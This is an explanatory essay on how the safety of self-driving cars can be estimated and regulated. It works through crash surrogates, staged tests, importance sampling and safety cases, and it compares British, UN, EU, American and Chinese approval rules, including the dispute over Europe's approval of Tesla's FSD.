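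Minor crashes can predict serious ones only if the ratio between them is known and stable. In Waymo's own data, that ratio differs from the one for human drivers. About 5.7% of injury crashes in the human benchmark involve a serious injury or death. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. The human ratio overestimated serious crashes in this case, and it could underestimate them for another hazard.

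The milder events also need to have the same causes as the serious ones. A software update that prevents gentle bumps in traffic would lower the crash rate without making the car better at avoiding a child who runs out from behind a van. A better stand-in for that danger would be how often the car passes a hidden gap too fast to stop, because the same speed would cause the collision if a child were there.

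### Staged scenarios

Instead of waiting for a hazard, testers can stage it on a track or in simulation and multiply the failure rate by how often the hazard occurs:

failures per mile = encounters per mile × share of encounters that end in failure,

added up over all the kinds of hazard. Suppose a child runs out in front of a car once in ten million miles, an invented figure. If the car avoids the dummy in 300 staged runs, its failure rate in that scenario is probably below 1%, which means less than one collision per billion miles. Showing the same by ordinary driving would take three billion miles.

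This works only if the staged encounters are as varied and difficult as the real ones. If the dummy always appears 15 metres ahead and real children sometimes appear at eight, the result will be too optimistic. The encounter rate must also be right, and the list of hazards must be complete. In Waymo's simulations of the fatal crashes in Chandler, its software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is useful evidence about those kinds of crash, but not about how the cars would handle the San Antonio flood.

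Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source Level 4 system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It passed only six of 14 driving competencies. Its estimated crash rate was about three per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human average, and the tests also uncovered previously unknown dangerous scenarios. An outside tester can therefore expose a poor system without putting it on a public road. But a crash rate that high is easy to detect, so the result doesn't show that the same tests could tell a very good system from a slightly better one.

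### Simulation with more danger in it

When a simulator makes dangerous behaviour much more common than it really is, as in the method of Feng, Liu and colleagues, testers have to correct the result for the exaggeration. Statisticians call the technique importance sampling. If a situation *x* has probability *p*(*x*) on the road and *q*(*x*) in the simulator, each simulated crash counts as

weight = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*).

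The crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of simulated encounters. Suppose a child runs out on one pass in 100,000 in real life, but on half the passes in the simulator. Each crash with the child then has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5, or 1/50,000. If the simulator runs 2,000 passes and the car hits the child in 20 of them, the estimated rate is 20 / (2,000 × 50,000), or one collision in five million passes. Without the exaggeration, a tester would need about 100 million passes to see 20 collisions, so the method needs 50,000 times fewer passes in this invented case.

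The correction is exact only if *p*(*x*) is right. If children really run out once in 10,000 passes, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate, however many simulations the tester runs. Estimating *p*(*x*) well requires many recordings of children near roads, so the method still needs rare data, though less of it.

A situation that the simulator leaves out, such as a flood, contributes nothing to the estimate. Making a situation rarer in the simulator than it is on the road can also make the estimate unreliable, because a single crash can change it greatly. In the example, ordinary passes without a child are twice as common on the road as in the simulator, so a crash in one of them has a weight of about two. One such crash would raise the estimate from one in five million to about one in 1,000, and the tester would need many more runs to find out whether that figure was close to the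 truth or due to chance.

Finally, the simulated car has to fail in the same situations as the real one. Many simulators give the planning software a perfect list of nearby objects, which leaves out the missed detections that make small children hard to protect. Simulated children also have to hesitate, turn back and hide behind cars as real ones do. Researchers can partly check a simulator against Waymo's road data. If it correctly predicts how often the fleet has minor collisions and hard braking near pedestrians, then it is more credible when it estimates deaths, which are too rare to measure from the miles the fleet has driven so far.

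## Rules and proposals for proving safety before deployment

A company cannot drive far enough before launch to show that its cars rarely kill children, so regulators have to decide what other evidence to accept. In Britain and the European Union, an authority must examine that evidence before the car carries the public. American federal law leaves the decision to the manufacturer and relies on recalls if the car proves unsafe.

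| Where | Who decides | Standard | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Transport secretary | As safe as a careful and competent human driver | Act passed in 2024, safety principles still in draft |
| UN regulation | Approval authority of each country that applies it | No unreasonable risk, and as safe as a competent and careful driver | Countries can object until the end of January 2027 |
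| EU, for Tesla's supervised system | One national authority, then a committee of member states | At least as safe as existing rules require | Dutch approval in April, EU vote possible on 15 December |
| United States | Manufacturer | Federal vehicle standards, which do not test how driverless software drives | New rules and bills under discussion |
| California | Two state agencies | Staged testing and the company's own declaration that the car is safe | Permits in use |
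| China | National ministries and cities | Staged pilots on approved roads | Pilots under way |

### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets Britain's transport secretary authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely and legally". Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use must make British roads safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the existing legal benchmark for human driving.

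The Act requires the government to turn that phrase into a statement of safety principles. The draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), lists ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should, for example, obey speed limits and temporary roadworks, anticipate hazards and adapt to the weather. Waymo's cars fell short of these principles when they drove into floods and closed lanes. Vehicles should also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users" and take care around children.

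The government wants to test whether a vehicle behaves like a careful driver, rather than measure how many people it injures. British driving examiners have helped to adapt their assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar method for lane-keeping systems, using as its standard a driver good enough to train as a driving examiner. Examiners can learn a lot about a human from a short drive because they can assume ordinary eyesight and common sense, which they can't assume of software. In autumn 2025, a Waymo car might have driven well in front of an examiner all day and then driven past a stopped school bus.

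*Automated vehicles* rejects a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Its reasons are that British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results, local collision records are unreliable, and crash figures are available only after authorisation. These are good objections to a target based on crashes, but they don't apply to results a developer can measure before authorisation, such as how often a car stops for a child dummy.

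The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final principles to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). Britain launched a pilot programme in May, Future Transport News reports in *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles*, but has not yet settled the details of full authorisation.

### The UN regulation

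In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that they cover systems at Level 3 and above and exclude driver assistance.

The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. Parties to the 1958 agreement, which include the EU countries, Britain and Japan, approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The United States and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, under which each country decides whether to write the rules into its own law. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on the rules, all in favour.

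After that vote, the United Nations (2026) issued a notice, dated 30 July, that gave the parties six months to object. The regulation, numbered 185 in draft, will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object. Even then, each country will decide whether to allow driverless cars on public roads, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) points out.

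According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, a manufacturer must have a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, with internal and external audits. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the car is free from unreasonable risk, and support it with simulation, track tests and road tests. Authorities can demand further tests and must judge whether the simulations are credible. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report safety problems.

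The draft contains no numerical limit. It requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which leaves much to interpretation. Regulators could attribute the Santa Monica collision to Waymo's car, for passing a school queue at 17 mph, or to the girl, for running out. One country might therefore approve a car that another refuses.

The regulation also requires self-driving systems to meet the safety level of a competent and careful human driver, but does not specify how to measure it. In May 2026, Britain proposed that each manufacturer explain how it applies this standard, either by comparing the car with a model driver or by assessing the car's behaviour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that the question was still on the working group's agenda for a meeting on 7 to 11 December, along with end-to-end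 systems.

### How Europe is approving Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's FSD falls outside the new UN regulation because the human remains the driver. EU law lets one country provisionally approve a technology that existing rules don't cover, if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe as those rules require. The Netherlands did this for FSD in April 2026. Other member states may individually recognise the Dutch approval, and 12 of the 27 allowed the system by late November, according to Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ*.

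EU-wide approval needs the votes of 15 member states with at least 65% of the population. According to Prior's headline, Tesla is three votes short, but national approval does not commit a country to voting yes. Just Auto reported that Estonia had allowed FSD while still undecided about its EU vote. Germany's transport minister backs approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). The committee may vote on 15 December, according to the *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group that opposes a quick decision.

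Tesla's evidence for FSD's safety is thin. The company compared FSD cars driven by its own engineers with cars driven manually by ordinary owners, according to *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, The News International's summary of a Reuters investigation. The FSD cars covered only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles. At Waymo's human benchmark of about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would have a 68% chance of driving 100,000 miles without an injury crash, so a clean record over that distance would prove very little.

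The choice of drivers is an even bigger weakness, because a professional engineer on a test drive is likely to correct more of the software's errors than a bored owner. Tesla also used indirect measures, such as horn use, indicator use and hard braking. Researchers told Reuters that some of these are poor signs of crash risk, and Tesla states in its small print that the results are not "causal estimates".

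Outsiders cannot easily check the rest because Tesla asked for its safety file to stay sealed, according to Popa (2026) in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*. RDW says correct use of the system makes "a positive contribution to road safety". ETSC replies that RDW would have to show that FSD creates no new risks and has a benefit beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires. That is the right comparison, since a new European car without FSD still has automatic braking.

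Reuters also obtained e-mails in which Tesla disputed RDW's €365,000 invoice for five months of work and RDW proposed a less thorough review. RDW says it assesses every manufacturer "objectively and independently". The e-mails don't prove otherwise, but they are a reason to publish the evidence so others can check it.

The other dispute is over speed. A Swedish official told Reuters that Sweden would vote in favour only if Tesla removed the function that lets FSD exceed the speed limit, Claims Journal reported in June. Tesla has since promised that the cars will go no more than 10% over the limit, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*. With the brakes and delay assumed earlier, a car at 30 km/h stops in about nine metres, while a car going 10% faster, at 33 km/h, is still travelling at 16 km/h at that point.

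Denmark's road authority says the driver is fully responsible for the vehicle's speed. This determines who is to blame after a crash, but it doesn't make the driver more likely to prevent one.

### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but none tests how well a driverless car drives. NHTSA can question a certification later. In September 2026, NHTSA began examining how Tesla had certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, Dagens PS reports. Three months earlier, the agency had moved to drop the brake pedal requirement for fully automated vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026).

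Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the US administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

Two bills in Congress would change more. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February, would stop states from banning automated driving systems and let companies earn money during testing, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs*. An earlier draft, described in FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*, would also have made companies report their commercial mileage every quarter, a figure missing from NHTSA's crash reports.

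The BUILD America 250 Act would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard for self-driving trucks and other commercial vehicles. Under the standard, manufacturers would use a safety case to show that their vehicles are at least as safe as human-driven ones. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, the case would have to cover skills such as detecting vulnerable road users and recognising school buses. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* describes only a committee vote, by 62 to 2 in May, so its title is premature.

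Supporters prefer a safety case to fixed tests. Marc Scribner, a policy analyst at the Reason Foundation, says "there isn't agreement yet" on the right performance standard or how to test it, according to Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026). He is right about the disagreement, but the manufacturer would certify its own safety case, so a weak argument could pass unless someone outside the company examined it.

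California also requires its own permits. Its DMV licenses testing with a safety driver, then testing without one, then deployment. To deploy, a company must define its operating limits, show that it can pay damages of $5 million, and certify that it has tested the cars and considers them safe. To carry paying passengers, it also needs a permit from the Public Utilities Commission.

In 2025 the California DMV proposed requiring at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage. Human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and at that rate an average driver would have a 71% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. Meeting the requirement would give a company some experience, but it wouldn't show that its cars are safe. The DMV's stronger power is to suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise in 2023.

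China also approves automated vehicles in stages. A national programme that began in 2023 lets selected carmakers put Level 3 and 4 vehicles on approved roads. In December 2025, the industry ministry cleared the first two Level 3 models, each restricted to certain roads and speeds. Cities such as Beijing run their own permit schemes for robotaxis.

### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe in Phoenix". The developer divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. A reviewer then looks for places where the evidence is weak or doesn't support the claim.

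UL 4600, a standard that the American organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a driverless vehicle must address. Philip Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the developer must consider, and requires an independent assessment. It does not prescribe particular tests or say how safe is safe enough, so a car can conform to it and still fall short of the level of safety a regulator requires.

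ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses systems that behave dangerously even when they work exactly as designed. The Waymo car that drove into the San Antonio flood, for example, had not malfunctioned. Engineers using the standard look for "triggering conditions", such as fog or a child's small body, that expose a weakness in the design. They classify situations as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe for the car, and they work to fix the known dangers and find unknown ones.

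But how can a developer estimate the dangers it has never seen? Statisticians have a method for this, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. The chance that the next case will be of a new kind is roughly

number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of cases seen.

If a fleet has recorded 2,000 hazards and 60 kinds have appeared only once, about 3% of future hazards will be of a kind it has never recorded. The estimate assumes conditions stay the same, so it would be too low for a fleet moving to a city with snow or more flooding.

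Safety cases can also fail because the people who write them want a particular answer. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. A robotaxi company with a launch date has the same temptation to assume its vehicles are safe and treat the safety case as paperwork.

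### One claim, down to its evidence

A developer cannot truthfully claim that a car moving at normal speed always avoids children emerging from between parked cars, because a child can appear too close for anyone to stop. The developer would have to make a weaker claim, such as that the car hits fewer than one in 100 of the children who run out in front of it. That claim depends on several others.

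| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car slows enough beside gaps that could hide a child | Records of speed and line of sight at each gap | Calculating the line of sight for an adult's height |
| The sensors detect her almost as soon as she appears | Recordings of whole approaches, with results by height and clothing | Misses that last for many frames |
| The software brakes at once, whatever label it gives her | Staged runs and simulation | A delay to avoid false alarms, or a new software version |
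| The brakes stop the car in the expected distance | Track tests | Rain or worn tyres |

Even when every row has good evidence, the four claims together are less certain than any one of them. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each claim, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

Suppose the developer completes the 300 clean runs needed to support that figure, all at 20 mph and with a child dummy that always appears at least 11 metres ahead. The car needs about 10 metres to stop. If one in 20 real children appears directly in the car's path within that stopping distance, the car will hit that child even if it works perfectly. The true failure rate is then at least 5%, but another thousand runs of the same test would not reveal it because the dummy never appears that close.

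The weakest assumption is that the children in the test appear as close to the car and as suddenly as real ones do. Engineers can't check this by repeating the test, however often they run it, because they would need to observe how children run into the road in real events, which they can't repeat.

Each time a car passes a gap, its sensors record where its view was blocked, so the developer can calculate how far ahead a one-metre-tall child would first have been visible, even if no child was there. Measuring how often and how fast children emerge requires recordings of streets near schools and homes.

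UL 4600 also calls for measurements that show whether an assumption still holds after launch. Here, the developer could track how often the car passes a hidden gap too fast to stop. If that happened more often than the safety case assumed, the developer would have to reconsider the case, even if no one had been hurt yet.

### How safe is safe enough?

The law reform bodies that advised the British government proposed three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who is never at fault in a crash, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone they consulted agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but opinions differed on how much safer.

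The best-known argument for a low safety threshold is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation. They simulated 500 possible futures and compared releasing cars that were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release nearly always saved more lives in the short term. In the long term, waiting never saved a significant number of lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Cars slightly safer than human drivers prevent some deaths from the start, and experience on the road helps to improve them.

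One of Koopman's main objections, developed in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), is that that comparison assumes someone knows the cars are 10% safer. Showing this from road deaths would take about 22 billion miles, or more than a century at Waymo's pace. A car that its developer believes is slightly safer could easily be more dangerous, so Koopman wants a margin for uncertainty. He also argues that a better average cannot excuse driving that would be negligent in a human, or shifting risk onto vulnerable people.

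Developers generally accept comparisons with human drivers but resist a single pass mark. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Waymo's Favarò and colleagues argue for weighing several kinds of evidence to decide whether any unreasonable risk remains. Industry respondents told the British government that a standard above "careful and competent" would be neither realistic nor measurable. Delay does harm if the cars are safer than human drivers. This is a reason to find quicker ways to test them, but it doesn't help to decide whether a particular car is safe.

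A hypothetical example shows where these standards differ. In a city where people do all the driving, crashes injure 1,000 people a year, including 40 child pedestrians. An automated fleet doing the same driving would injure 500 people, including 60 child pedestrians. In this example, the 20 extra child injuries all happen on residential streets around schools in the afternoon.

| Who drives | Children on foot injured | Other people injured | Total |
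|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers everywhere | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Automated cars everywhere | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| Automated cars, except on those streets in the afternoon | 40 | 480 | 520 |

The fleet easily meets the standard of being safer than the average driver. This standard measures the total benefit, but the fleet would pass without anyone having to notice the extra 20 injured children.

Whether the fleet is as good as a careful driver depends on the test. If careful drivers would injure 700 people a year, the fleet injures fewer in total. But a driving examiner who watched it pass a school queue too fast would fail it. Here, the British draft's focus on behaviour protects people better than a comparison of totals, provided that the examiner tests that situation.

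Under a rule that self-driving cars must not make any group less safe, a fleet that put children at more risk than before would fail, even if it were safer overall. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warns that aggregate comparisons can hide such differences. Taken literally, though, the rule is too strict. If an analyst checks 20 groups that are all as safe as before, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly worse by luck. A regulator would need to name a few groups in advance, and children are an obvious choice because they can't judge traffic as adults do.

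Detecting the problem also takes time, because a small trial produces too few injuries to rule out chance. If 40 injured children were expected, chance alone would produce 60 or more about one time in 500. In a trial a tenth as large, where four were expected, chance would produce six or more about one time in five.

A regulator could set a fixed limit on injuries per mile. If driving in the city totals 250 million miles a year, the fleet injures two people per million miles, so it would pass a limit of three and fail a limit of one. Injuries to children would affect the result only if the regulator set a separate limit for children.

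The last row of the table shows an alternative to both early release and waiting. Keeping the fleet off the dangerous streets in the afternoon still prevents 480 of the 500 injuries and leaves children no worse off than before. A regulator should therefore first ask whether operating limits can exclude the danger. If the cars were worse with children on every street, no such limit would work, and the choice would be much harder. In that case, I would still refuse a general release if a specific repair was months away, but not if it was decades away, because the 500 people injured each year during the wait also matter.

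### What a reliability requirement could contain

A regulator could start by setting a target rate and a confidence level. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest one death per ten million hours of operation. At 25 mph, that is one per 250 million miles, almost three times as many miles per death as the American average. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target would take 750 million miles without a death, or about three and a half years of Waymo's driving. Before launch, the target would have to apply to staged encounters instead. Running one scenario 300 times without a failure would take 75 hours if each run lasts 15 minutes. That is a practical amount of track time, but one scenario provides only a small part of the evidence.

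Companies should publish separate safety results for children. Koopman's objection to shifting risk and Jie Zhang's call for more openness both support this. The British draft mentions children but doesn't require companies to publish results for them. To produce those results, developers would have to label children in their recordings and repeat the staged runs with a child dummy, which might roughly double the cost of those runs. They could also publish the ages of injured pedestrians at almost no cost.

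Koopman's criticism of Waymo's mileage record implies that companies should retest after software updates, and the UN rules cover safety over the vehicle's whole life. Running every test for each release would be expensive. Even 59 runs in each of 24 scenarios would take 354 hours on a track. Companies could run most of the tests in simulation and use the track for situations that the update might affect. They would also need to repeat some tests that seem unrelated to the update, because updates can have effects that engineers don't expect, as when a new prediction method changed how Waymo's cars treated school buses.

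UL 4600 and the UN regulation both provide for outside assessment. RDW's disputed invoice for €365,000 is a rough guide to the price, and comes to less than €100 a car for a fleet the size of Waymo's in June 2026. A deeper review would cost more, and a shortage of qualified assessors could cause delays. The assessor should also be free to publish an unfavourable result, though a company paying for the review may not want that.

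The trigger for suspension is the hardest part to design. California can already suspend permits, but officials decide case by case. A rule fixed in advance would leave less room for pressure from the company or the public. Suppose a regulator tolerates an average of one illegal school-bus pass a month and suspends the fleet after four in a month. A fleet that averaged exactly one a month would still have about a 21% chance of being suspended within a year by chance. Raising the trigger to five would cut that to about 4%, but a faulty fleet would stay on the road longer.

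Suspending a self-driving fleet can also cause injuries. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have about 12 more injury crashes than its cars over the four million miles the fleet drives in a week. If the cars have a fault around school buses, suspending driving on school routes at school times would therefore be better than stopping every car.
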